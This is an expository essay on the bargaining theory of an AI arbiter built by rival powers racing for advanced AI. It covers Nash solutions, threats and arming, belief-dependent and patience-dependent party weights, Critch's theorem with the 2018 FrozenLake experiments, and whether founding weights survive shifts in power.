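So far, the disagreement point has been a given pair of numbers. For rivals racing to build advanced AI, it might come from their chances of winning. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two camps racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which could take over the future on its owner's behalf. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each camp's utility is 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

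With even odds, fighting is worth 50 to each camp. But the welfarists could remove only the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and keep some copies of everything else. Tomasik supposes that a deal like this might be worth 60 to each side, so both should prefer it to fighting.

If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point becomes 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Tomasik illustrates this with a curved frontier on which the ecologists' utility is 100 minus one-hundredth of the square of the welfarists' utility. He finds that Nash's solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Solving the formula exactly gives 88.9 and 33.3, which implies party weights of 0.6 for the ecologists and 0.4 for the welfarists.

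Using the odds as the weights would be a mistake. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the arbiter would pick a point on this frontier worth 98.4 to the ecologists and 12.5 to the welfarists. The welfarists would do better by racing, since a 20% chance of winning is worth 20 to them.

Tomasik thinks that compromises inevitably reflect power, whether or not that seems fair. He adds that a camp's odds of winning depend on its potential for growth as well as its current resources. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, for example, is small now but may grow a lot, so it shouldn't settle early for too little. Weights based on these odds would therefore lock in a forecast of the balance of power.

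Power isn't the only source of leverage. In another of Tomasik's examples, an AI that wants paperclips is twice as powerful as one that wants staples, so a natural split gives two thirds of the resources to paperclips. Then someone invents a staple with room for paperclips inside. The AI that wants staples can now offer to include some paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources, and both AIs can benefit.

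A party can also gain leverage from its ability to do damage. In an online discussion about merging AIs, one participant argued that if a paperclip-making AI had a button that could destroy half of everything its rival valued, the merged AI would give paperclips a higher priority. The AI wouldn't have to press the button or start an arms race, because both sides would take the predicted losses from a conflict into account.

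Nash's formula gives the same result on Tomasik's frontier. If the two sides have even odds of winning a fight, it gives the ecologists about 63 and the welfarists about 61. Suppose the ecologists then acquire a button that would cut what the welfarists expect from a fight from 50 to 25. The deal then gives the ecologists 75 and the welfarists 50, and the ecologists' party weight rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

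In the running example, the same kind of button would not change the deal. Halving B's no-deal utility from 20 to 10 leaves Nash's solution at Z, because Z is at a corner of the frontier and the change is too small to move the solution away from it. A party therefore has to know the shape of the frontier to work out how much its threats would help it.

### Choosing threats and arming before the talks

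Another participant objected that the rule would give the paperclip-maker a reason to build the button. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already extended his theory to cover threats the parties choose themselves. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as a two-stage game. First, each party independently picks a threat, and the result of carrying out both threats becomes the disagreement point. Then the parties get the Nash solution for that disagreement point.

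Each party wants the threat that will improve its final deal, which may differ from the action that would serve it best if the talks failed. Since the final deal is always on the frontier, one party can improve its payoff only at the other's expense. Nash showed that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of threats that neither party would want to change alone, and that every equilibrium leads to the same final payoffs.

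The model requires the parties to be bound by their threats. If A would hurt itself by carrying one out, B may not believe it. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce note that this is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Their earlier paper, from 2007, models two parties who act and make offers in every period until they sign an enforceable contract. If both are certain to be rational, almost any efficient split can be an equilibrium. But if there is a small chance that either is stubborn, each can secure nearly its payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding that amount in every period and carrying out its threat from that game while it waits.

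In Nash's game, threats use up no resources if the parties reach a deal, but weapons do. Suppose that in the running example each party can arm before the talks, which lowers its payoff by 3 points whether or not there is a deal. Before subtracting those points, the disagreement point is (40, 20) if neither party arms, (60, 10) if only A arms, (20, 45) if only B arms, and (30, 10) if both do. The parties then use Nash's solution. If only A arms, for instance, the deal is (77.5, 45), and A has 74.5 after subtracting the 3 points for its weapons.

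| Final utilities (A, B) | B doesn't arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't arm | 70, 60 | 58.1, 63.8 |
| A arms | 74.5, 45 | 67, 57 |

A and B are each better off arming, whatever the other does. So both arm, and they agree on Z as they would have if neither had armed, but each has wasted 3 points. The prospect of an arbiter could therefore start an arms race even if everyone expects the talks to succeed.

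*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies how the choice of solution affects this incentive. In its model, two parties claim the same land. Each divides its people between making weapons and making goods, and the weapons determine each side's chance of winning a war. The parties then split the land by a rule they both knew in advance. More weapons mean a stronger threat but fewer goods, so arming moves the disagreement point and also shrinks the frontier.

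They compared the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions with a third rule, equal sacrifice, under which both parties fall short of their best possible deal by the same amount. Between identical parties, all three rules split the land in half. But the egalitarian rule leads to the most weapons, Kalai-Smorodinsky to fewer, and equal sacrifice to the fewest, so both parties do best under equal sacrifice.

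Under the egalitarian rule, a party that arms takes a larger share of the surplus, but the surplus shrinks, which hurts both sides. Under equal sacrifice, weapons help a party only indirectly, by lowering the best deal its rival could get, and they also lower its own best deal. Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's solution out of the proofs because it was hard to analyse alongside the others, but in their simulations it behaved much like Kalai-Smorodinsky.

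The advantage of equal sacrifice depends on the parties being fairly similar. In numerical tests with large differences between them, there was sometimes no rule that both preferred. This makes the result less reassuring for an arbiter's builders, since a clear leader and a distant follower may not agree to discount threats. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* also finds that when the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or the egalitarian rule can support peace with no arming, whereas Nash's solution always leads to some arming.

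### Discounting threats

The running example roughly tests how much each rule rewards A for arming when B doesn't. The table leaves out the cost of weapons.

| Rule | Deal before A arms | Deal after A arms | A's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 71.0, 58.1 | 76.4, 47.1 | 5.5 |
| Nash | 70, 60 | 77.5, 45 | 7.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 71.8, 56.4 | 79.5, 41.0 | 7.7 |
| Egalitarian | 73.3, 53.3 | 83.3, 33.3 | 10 |

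The order fits the findings of Anbarci and colleagues, even though A and B are not identical. If A had to give up 6 points to arm, arming would leave A worse off under equal sacrifice but not under the other rules. If A had to give up only 3 points, it would arm under all of them. Equal sacrifice also has the egalitarian rule's drawback of needing utilities that the parties can compare.

More directly, the parties could ignore the arming by using the disagreement point from some date before either of them armed. The deal would then stay at Z however much A spent on weapons. This works in the example because Z gives A 70, which is more than the 60 it would get by walking away. But if A grew strong enough to expect 75 without a deal, it would refuse Z. A rule can therefore ignore a party's threats only while that party prefers the deal to carrying them out. And if the parties anticipated the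 date, they would arm before it.

The parties might instead try to discount only threats to destroy things. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces several well-known solutions to contests in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Carrying out a threat that lowers A's utility by 1 point and B's by 3 would raise A's utility minus B's by 2. One of these solutions splits the best possible total equally and then adjusts for half of this difference, so having the threat available could bring A an extra point, even though carrying it out would leave A worse off.

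One objection to removing rewards for threats is that whether something counts as a threat can depend on when the talks begin. A baker who has already made a loaf can either sell it to a customer or throw it away. If the rule treats throwing it away as a threat, the customer need pay only a cent, and the baker can't cover his costs. If he had phoned the customer before baking, refusing to bake would have been an ordinary business decision. A country that built data centres only its rival could use well would be in the baker's position, so it might wait for a deal before building them.

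With three or more parties, groups can make threats too. Two of three countries might threaten to build an arbiter without the third, leaving it to face them both. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's conditions to this case. They require a group's threat to be consistent, meaning it must itself be a solution to the bargain the group would face on its own, given what smaller groups within it could threaten. This would rule out a threat by two countries that could never agree on an arbiter between themselves.

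### Why caution can cost a party

A party's attitude to risk also affects its share. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when the parties bargain over riskless outcomes, a party that becomes more risk-averse gets a worse deal under Nash's solution.

Suppose A and B are dividing a stock of resources and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is proportional to its share. B's is proportional to the square root of its share, which makes B cautious. B is as happy with a guaranteed quarter of the stock as with a coin toss for all of it. Starting from an equal split, moving 1% of the stock to A raises A's gain by 2% but lowers B's by only about 1%. The product of the gains therefore rises, and it keeps rising as more of the stock moves to A, until A has two thirds.

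The same thing happens if the alternative to a deal is war. If each side has an even chance of winning the whole stock, Nash's solution gives A about 63% and B about 37%, although the two are equally strong. Tomasik points out that risk aversion makes compromise more attractive, just as it makes people buy insurance. The cautious party gets worse terms because it gains a lot from a deal, so it would do better to convince its rival that it likes taking risks.

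The effect can reverse when the deal itself involves a lottery. After A arms in the running example, Nash's solution includes a 25% chance of X, an outcome worse for B than no deal. If B is more cautious, so that it values Z at about 77 and no deal at about 32 on the same scale from 0 to 100, the chance of X falls to about 13%. Nash's solution gives B better terms because a more cautious B needs them to accept the risk of X.

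## Why agreed weights may shift when the parties differ in beliefs or patience

Harsanyi's theorem gives the arbiter fixed weights, but only if the parties agree on how likely events are. Rival governments often disagree about this, and when they do, both may prefer an arbiter whose weights change with events.

Suppose A and B disagree about whether a breakthrough in chip design will happen in the arbiter's first year. A gives it a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2. The breakthrough wouldn't change how much either party values policies X, Y and Z from the running example. The arbiter could choose Z whatever happens, which gives A 70 and B 60. Or it could choose X if the breakthrough happens and Y if it doesn't. A thinks this second plan has an 80% chance of producing X, so A expects 80. B thinks it has an 80% chance of producing Y, so B also expects 80, and both prefer this plan to Z.

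### Deriving the shift

Each party judges the possible policies by its own beliefs before the arbiter starts work. Critch proved that every policy that is Pareto-optimal by those judgments uses A's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves A, and B's beliefs to estimate how well it serves B. Such a policy also multiplies each party's founding weight by the probability that party gave to whatever the arbiter has since observed.

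With two parties and one observation, the proof is short. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that A and B give to the breakthrough. A plan specifies one action, E, for the case where the breakthrough happens and another, N, for the case where it doesn't. As before, any Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities:

w_A × [q_A × u_A(E) + (1 − q_A) × u_A(N)] + w_B × [q_B × u_B(E) + (1 − q_B) × u_B(N)]

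We can regroup the terms by what the arbiter observes:

[w_A × q_A × u_A(E) + w_B × q_B × u_B(E)] + [w_A × (1 − q_A) × u_A(N) + w_B × (1 − q_B) × u_B(N)]

The first bracket depends only on E and the second only on N, so the arbiter can maximise them separately. If the breakthrough happens, it should act as if A's weight were w_A × q_A and B's were w_B × q_B. If the parties agree on the probability, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

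Equal founding weights produce the gamble that both parties wanted. If the breakthrough happens, the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the arbiter picks X. If it doesn't happen, the ratio becomes 1 to 4 and the arbiter picks Y.

Critch and Russell illustrate why fixed weights can't always do this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects a utility of 27. But a robot with fixed weights ignores the colour. It gives the whole cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives it all to Alice if her weight is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of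 these options tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

### How far the weights can move

If neither A nor B changes their beliefs and the event can recur independently each year, each occurrence multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by four. After three occurrences in a row, weights that started equal would be 64 to 1 in A's favor. Even if B started with nine times A's weight, two occurrences in a row would put A ahead by 16 to 9.

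Each year without the event divides the ratio by four. Suppose the event happens in 60% of years. A's estimate of 0.8 is then wrong, but A would still tend to gain weight because B's 0.2 is further off. Over 50 years we would expect about 30 years with the event and 20 without, which would give A about a million times B's weight.

If the event really happens in half of all years, A and B are equally wrong and neither wins. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* describes this case for two traders, whose shares of consumption swing between almost nothing and almost everything and never settle. In the running example, parties who had hoped for stability might find this worse than losing, because the arbiter would choose X whenever the event had happened in more than half of the years so far, Y whenever it had happened in fewer than half, and Z when it had happened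 in exactly half.

The weights move less if the parties update their beliefs as they observe events. Suppose each party starts as if it had already watched for five years, with A having seen the event in four of them and B in one. If the event then happens three years in a row, A gives the three occurrences probabilities of 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, while B gives them 1/5, 1/3 and 3/7. The ratio of their weights reaches 20 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 with fixed beliefs. If the event happens in 60% of years over the long run, both parties' forecasts approach 0.6 and the ratio settles at around 3.4 to 1.

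B never gets the lost weight back, though. By then it forecasts as well as A does, but A keeps more than three times B's weight because A's beliefs were closer to the truth when they built the arbiter. This rule lets the weights shift over time, but the parties' beliefs at the founding affect them permanently.

### Accurate forecasters in markets

Economists have found a similar pattern in markets. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes the economist Paul Cootner, who argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, giving their forecasts more influence on prices.

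Standard theory holds that competition in a complete market, where people can trade on every possible event, leads to an allocation that is Pareto-optimal as judged by each trader's own beliefs, so the same mathematics applies. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only a consumer's beliefs and patience determine whether that consumer survives in the long run or ends up with a vanishing share. Starting shares and attitudes to risk don't affect this outcome. This suggests that hard bargaining over an arbiter's founding weights might affect only the early decades.

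The result depends on the market being complete. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, other features of people's preferences can affect who survives, and accurate forecasters may not survive. An arbiter is also likely to be incomplete in this sense, because it can settle bets only on things that it can observe and that both parties agreed to let it act on.

The comparison is weaker as a justification for shifting the weights. When good forecasters get richer, prices become more accurate, which is useful to everyone. But when an arbiter gives more weight to a party that predicted chip breakthroughs well, it also gives more weight to what that party wants, which may have nothing to do with chips. Critch calls this a little counterintuitive. If the parties only wanted good forecasts, the arbiter could use the best available ones without changing the weights.

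### Reporting beliefs honestly

Applying the rule requires knowing what each party believes. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a later paper on the theorem, one reviewer suggested that parties would have a reason to report their beliefs truthfully, since the arbiter rewards whoever's model best explains the observations. Another reviewer thought the parties might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

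The first reviewer's suggestion fails in the cake example. Suppose Alice, who is 90% sure the cake is red, claims that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's is 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which is close enough for the robot to split the cake. Alice now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an even split. Alice gains by hiding her confidence because her weight now falls less if she is wrong, while Bob's falls as much as before if he is wrong. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems his theorem leaves unsolved.

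Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption for rivals with intelligence services. If B gives the breakthrough a low probability because its spies have seen the failed prototypes, A should want to know about those failures before betting. Critch suggests that A might give up some of its weight in exchange for B's information. But once B has shared it, the parties may no longer disagree, and they would then have no reason to bet.

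### The 2018 experiments

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small program that follows the rule. It moves one square at a time around a grid called FrozenLake and gets a reward for reaching a goal. Party 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of sending the program to the wrong square.

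In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The program set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. Party 2 had given each success a probability of 0.8, so its weight relative to party 1's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about a sixth, of its starting value.

In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. Party 1 had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and the program headed for goal 2. Nothing later could have restored that weight, since any number multiplied by zero is zero. A party to a real arbiter should therefore never claim to be certain of anything.

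Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing party would notice it was losing, since it might then be tempted to stop cooperating. At each step of both runs, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world the loser believed in and averaged the loser's reward. In the first run, party 2's expected reward held up until the program turned, then fell sharply. In the second run, party 1 could see after one move that the program would never reach goal 1.

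The experiments illustrate the theorem, but they don't test whether an agreement like this would last. They consisted of only two runs on one small grid, the parties were mathematical models, and neither could leave. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for more experiments in richer environments.

### Why the loser will want to reopen the deal

B accepted the gamble because it thought the arbiter had only a 20% chance of choosing X. Once the breakthrough happens, B has the same reason to break the agreement as the loser of a draw over the weights. It might also argue that it was unlucky rather than wrong, since events with a 20% chance are not unusual.

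Critch and Russell recognise the difficulty. They suggest that making the bets in a contract explicit could help negotiators find deals both sides like, provided the parties stay willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They leave for future work the case where the parties keep some control over the system, which is presumably usual for states.

The parties could make breaking the deal less tempting by requiring that neither ever falls below its no-deal utility, which is 40 for A and 20 for B. After a breakthrough, the arbiter uses a lottery between X and Z that gives A 90 and B 20. Otherwise it uses a lottery between Y and Z that gives A 40 and B about 77. At the founding, A expects 80 and B expects about 66, so both still prefer this to a guaranteed Z. Compared with the gamble without a floor, A's expected utility is unchanged and B's is 14 points lower. The floor works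 only while the no-deal utilities stay the same, and a later shift in power could change them.

A similar argument supports limits on financial markets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a criterion for judging welfare when traders hold different beliefs, and describes circumstances in which this criterion favours restrictions such as borrowing limits. A borrowing limit restricts how much a confident trader can stake, much as the floor does for A and B.

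### Spurious unanimity

Some economists object to the gamble even if everyone would honour it, since A and B want it only because they hold contradictory beliefs about the breakthrough. In 1997 the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain the objection with two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they each bet a dollar on it. The trades have the same mathematical form, and everyone involved wants to go ahead. But an onlooker might reasonably ask Ann and Bill to think again, because they can't both be right about oil, and has no such reason to question the fruit swap,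 because nobody can be mistaken in liking apples.

Gilboa and colleagues still want to allow some deals between people who disagree. In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company and gives it a 90% chance of success. Barry gives it 30% but is willing to take the risk, so he puts up the money. They could both hold Agnes's belief and still want the deal, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement. Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose that one option counts as better than another only if everyone affected prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it.

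The gamble fails this test against Z because no shared probability for the breakthrough would make both parties prefer it. A would prefer the gamble only if that probability were above 0.7, and B only if it were below 0.4. But the gamble passes against no deal, because both would prefer it at any shared probability between 0.4 and 0.8. So under this test, A and B may choose the gamble over having no arbiter, but it doesn't qualify as an improvement on Z, a compromise they could have had anyway.

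Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test: using any one person's beliefs, everyone must be better off with the deal. The gamble fails this test even against no deal, because by B's beliefs A should expect only 20, half of what A would get with no deal. Policy Z passes both tests against no deal because it doesn't depend on the breakthrough.

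One reply to the objection is that, on a strict reading of decision theory, probabilities and utilities are both just parts of a mathematical summary of someone's choices, so there is no more reason to second-guess A's probabilities than its tastes. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but don't find it very helpful. People ask experts for forecasts and criticise each other's beliefs as unreasonable, but they rarely do either with tastes.

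A more practical reply is that a bet may be the only deal the parties will accept. Suppose each side is so confident of winning the race to build advanced AI that it expects 75 without a deal. No policy or lottery in the running example gives both sides 75, so at least one would reject any arrangement that doesn't depend on the breakthrough. Each side values the bet at 80, so both would accept it. An outside economist might call their agreement spurious, but it would still stop the race, at least until one side lost the bet.

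If the parties accept the objection, they can give the arbiter a single set of probabilities, such as an average of their own, and keep the party weights fixed. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already supported a version of this in 2004, when they and Dov Samet proved that if a society defers to unanimous preferences only where its members agree on the relevant probabilities, it should average both their utilities and their probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues think this suits decisions a country has to make as a whole, such as whether to go to war. An arbiter's decisions seem to be of this kind. In the running example, an arbiter with averaged beliefs and equal weights picks Z whatever happens, so neither party loses after expecting to win.

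Both approaches assume precise probabilities, which the parties may not have. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the no-betting test might be too narrow for people who lack them. Most governments trying to predict what AI will do in ten years are probably in this position.

### When one party is more patient

Weights can also shift when the parties agree about every probability but differ in how much they care about the future. Economists describe this with a discount factor, the number by which a party multiplies its utility for each year of delay. Suppose A's is 0.99 and B's is 0.97. At the founding, a point of utility in year 50 is worth about 0.61 to A and 0.22 to B. If the founding weights are equal, the arbiter's plan therefore gives A about 2.8 times B's weight in year 50 and about 7.7 times in year 100.

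The shift from patience is slower than the shift from beliefs. Fifty years of greater patience give A a smaller advantage than a single breakthrough did. But it never reverses, and it starts without any evidence. The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people differ only in patience, the most patient will eventually own everything, and others proved versions of this in the early 1980s.

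Suppose the arbiter in the running example chooses a policy each year. With equal founding weights, it picks Z for 34 years. By then A's weight in the plan is just over twice B's, so the arbiter switches permanently to X. B may still accept this at the founding, because the plan is worth about 39 to B, averaged over all the years with B's own discounting, compared with 20 for no deal. But from year 34 onwards B gets nothing, and whoever governs B by then may not feel bound by their predecessors' impatience.

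B could also do better by pretending to be patient. If it claimed a discount factor of 0.99, the arbiter would choose Z every year, which is worth 60 to B.

The patient party can give way early in exchange for an advantage later. For example, the arbiter could follow Y for 10 years, Z for the next 61, and X from then on. When each party discounts at its own rate, this plan is worth about 78 to A and 64 to B. Both prefer it to having Z for ever, which is worth 70 and 60. The plan is Pareto-optimal and corresponds to founding weights that favour B by a little over two to one.

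The parties' choice of units also matters. If they apply range scaling to whole plans instead of single years, B starts with three times A's weight, because B's concern is concentrated in the early years. A's weight then takes about 54 years to equal B's.

### Time inconsistency in group decisions

A plan like this works only if the parties don't restart it. If in year 34 they ask the arbiter for a new plan, with equal weights and years counted from that date, it will choose Z for another 34 years and postpone X. If it makes a new plan every year, it will never reach X. A's weight then never grows, but the arbiter keeps abandoning its plans even though it has learned nothing new.

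This can also happen when A and B want exactly the same things. Suppose the arbiter can give each of them 100 points on one date or 101.5 points a year later. If the first date is today, it takes the 100, because the parties discount a one-year delay by 2% on average. If the first date is a century away, it plans to wait for the 101.5, because at that distance A's preferences count for much more than B's and the average discount for one more year is only about 1.2%. After the century has passed, an arbiter that recalculates from the new date will switch to the 100.

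The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that if a group's members discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences will be time-inconsistent, unless it follows one member's preferences alone. That means the group will sometimes rank two options one way in advance and the other way when the time comes, even though each member's own ranking stays the same.

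An arbiter could keep to its original plan by always measuring time from the founding date. This is easier for a machine than for a parliament, which can't bind its successors. But the weights then shift towards A on a schedule B knows in advance, so B will have strong reason to demand a restart before year 34. If B gets one each time it asks, the parties end up with Z forever. At the founding, both preferred ten years of Y, followed by a long stretch of Z and then X, to that outcome.

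## Whether founding weights survive a shift in power

B can demand a restart, but the arbiter can refuse unless B has some way to leave or fight. Under the same condition, the arbiter can refuse a party that has grown stronger since the founding and wants its weight to reflect that. This is the basis for the claim that founding weights preserve the balance of power that existed when the parties built the arbiter.

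The claim assumes that the weights reflect power at the founding and that later changes in power don't change the weights. The first assumption holds under any bargaining solution that starts from what each party would get without a deal. The second depends on what a party can do once it has more power than its weight reflects.

### Three arbiters

Suppose A and B divide 100 units of resources a year. The winner of a war would control all the resources, but the war would destroy 20 of the 100 units every year from then on. A would win with probability 0.7, so A expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 units a year from a war and B expects 24. Suppose they split the 20 units saved by peace equally, so that A gets 66 and B gets 34, and build an arbiter to enforce this division.

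Years later, B has grown, and A's chance of winning a war has fallen to 0.4, so A now expects 32 from fighting and B expects 48.

If neither party can leave, the split stays at 66 to 34. B would prefer to fight A, but the arbiter is strong enough to stop B.

If B can leave, it has an outside option worth 48. An arbiter designed to keep the peace, and otherwise to stay as close as possible to the original deal, raises B's share to 48 and leaves A with 52.

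If the parties bargain afresh, they again divide the saved 20 units equally. A gets 42 and B gets 58.

The last column of the table adds a second shift, in which A recovers its old strength.

| Arbiter | A's chance is 0.7 | A's chance falls to 0.4 | A's chance returns to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 66 / 34 | 66 / 34 | 66 / 34 |
| Either party can leave | 66 / 34 | 52 / 48 | 56 / 44 |
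| The parties bargain afresh | 66 / 34 | 42 / 58 | 66 / 34 |

These numbers assume that each shift surprises both parties and that they expect it to last. The claim about freezing holds for the first arbiter but not the third. Under the second, B's share doesn't move until B's chance of winning passes 42.5%, when war becomes worth more than 34 to B. The share then rises just enough to keep B from leaving, and B keeps some of the gain even after A recovers.

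### Contracts without full commitment

Economists have studied the middle case in detail, in the theory of contracts that either side may break when it gains by doing so. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) models two village households whose incomes vary from year to year. The household with the better year helps the other. No court enforces this, but a household that refuses to help loses all future help and may also face a penalty, such as a reprimand from the village council.

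Their rule concerns the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, the value to each household of one more unit of consumption. Households that could make binding promises would keep this ratio constant, as an arbiter with fixed weights does. Without binding promises, each distribution of income has a range of ratios at which both households are willing to stay in the arrangement. If last year's ratio is within this year's range, the households keep it. Otherwise they move it to the nearest end of the range, where one household is indifferent between staying and leaving.

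The same rule produces the middle row of the table. When A's chance of winning is 0.7, A needs at least 56 and B at least 24, so A's share can be anywhere from 56 to 76. When A's chance is 0.4, A's share has to be between 32 and 52. The founding share of 66 is above that range, so the arbiter lowers it to 52. When A's chance returns to 0.7, 52 is below the first range, so the arbiter raises it to 56.

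If each party's utility is the logarithm of its share, these shares translate into party weights, because maximizing the weighted sum of utilities divides the resources in proportion to the weights. A party with this utility function dislikes risk, so we have to treat B's 48 as a guaranteed settlement rather than a gamble on victory. The founding weights are 0.66 and 0.34, and after B's rise they become 0.52 and 0.48.

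*Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) shows that for a wide class of contracts like this one, a planner can carry past commitments forward as weights in its objective, so the arbiter needs no other record of the parties' history. Each time a party's threat to leave forces a concession, the planner increases that party's weight. In the example, A's weight stays at 0.66 and B's rises from 0.34 to about 0.61, which gives the ratio of 52 to 48.

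The logarithms also avoid the multiple solutions that, as Marimon and Werner (2021) note, such problems may have when preferences are linear. If B cared only about its total, it would be as content with 38 units one year and 58 the next as with 48 in both, and the arbiter would need another rule to choose between them.

B keeps 44 after A has recovered, even though the founding share of 34 would again be enough to stop it leaving. In an older model by the economists Coate and Ravallion, the terms return to the original whenever possible. Ligon and colleagues show that this wastes an opportunity, because nobody can then promise a household better terms in later years in return for helping its neighbour today. With such a promise, the household is willing to help more.

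They tested the theory on income and consumption data from three Indian villages. In all three, their model predicted actual consumption more closely than Coate and Ravallion's model or a model in which households share all risks. It explained how a household's consumption responds to changes in its income, but was worse at explaining differences between households, because the richer ones consumed less than it predicted. Perhaps richer households used less of their bargaining power than the model assumes. Villagers insuring each other against bad harvests differ greatly from rival states, but the economists Dixit, Grossman and Gul found a similar pattern in a model of two political parties that alternate in power. Each party's share depends on its past support as well as its current standing.

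The shares may eventually stop moving. Suppose a war would destroy 30 units instead of 20. The founding split is then 64 to 36. A's share has to be between 49 and 79 when A is strong, and between 28 and 58 when it is weak. These ranges overlap, so the split becomes 58 to 42 when B first gains power and never has to change again, however often power swings between these two positions.

Patience can have the same effect as a more destructive war. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, found that an efficient arrangement ends up sharing risk completely if people are patient enough, and never does if they are less patient. An earlier draft, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, states a stronger result. If some ideal division is sustainable, every efficient arrangement converges to an ideal division, so the parties' inability to commit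 makes no difference in the long run. These results depend on the parties' fortunes continuing to change. A party that expects to need help later has a reason to keep to the arrangement, but only the damage from fighting deters a party that has permanently gained power from breaking it.

The arbiter could increase the penalty for leaving. Ligon and colleagues prove that if the penalties are large enough, no household ever has reason to break the arrangement. In the example, B gains 14 units a year by leaving the original deal, so any penalty above 14 a year keeps the split at 66 to 34. With a penalty of 7, B's share would rise to 41. An arbiter without weapons might penalize B by cutting off its access to computer chips.

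The parties could also deposit resources with the arbiter and forfeit them if they leave. But a party that can store resources can also save them for use after leaving, and Ligon and colleagues find that storage could help or hurt overall.

### The case for freezing

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states would fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers was that a state may be unable to commit to a deal it will later have the power to break.

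Suppose A and B have no arbiter, and both know that A's chance of winning a war will be 0.7 in the first of two equally long periods and 0.4 in the second. If they bargain in each period, A gets 66 and then 42, an average of 54. If A attacks now and the war settles the dispute permanently, A expects 56 in each period. So A attacks, even though B would gladly promise not to use its future strength. B then expects an average of 24 instead of 46.

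Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this mechanism in general terms. The weaker side must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could take by force today. But once the weaker side has grown stronger, it may want to break the promise, and it certainly will if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The rival foresees this and uses its power while it still has it.

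A fixed share solves A's problem. If an arbiter guarantees A its 66 in both periods, A gets 10 units a year more than it would by attacking, and it no longer has to fear B's growth. A fixed share also gives the parties less reason to arm. When they bargain again, raising a party's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth 8 units a year to that party, but under an arbiter that nobody can leave it is worth nothing.

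B might be able to prevent a war without an arbiter by giving A 70 units in the first period instead of 66, which raises A's average to the 56 it expects from war. This works less well the longer B will be strong. Suppose A is strong for one year and weak for the next nine. A war is worth 560 units to A over the ten years. Bargaining would give A only 378 in the last nine, so B would have to give it 182 in the first year, when there are only 100 to divide. B would then need some way to commit to giving A more in the later years.

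An arbiter that B can leave may be enough to keep A from attacking. It gives A 66 and then 52 over the two equal periods, an average of 59, so A has no reason to attack. But if B's period of strength lasts more than two and a half times as long as A's, A's average falls below 56 and A has a reason to attack again.

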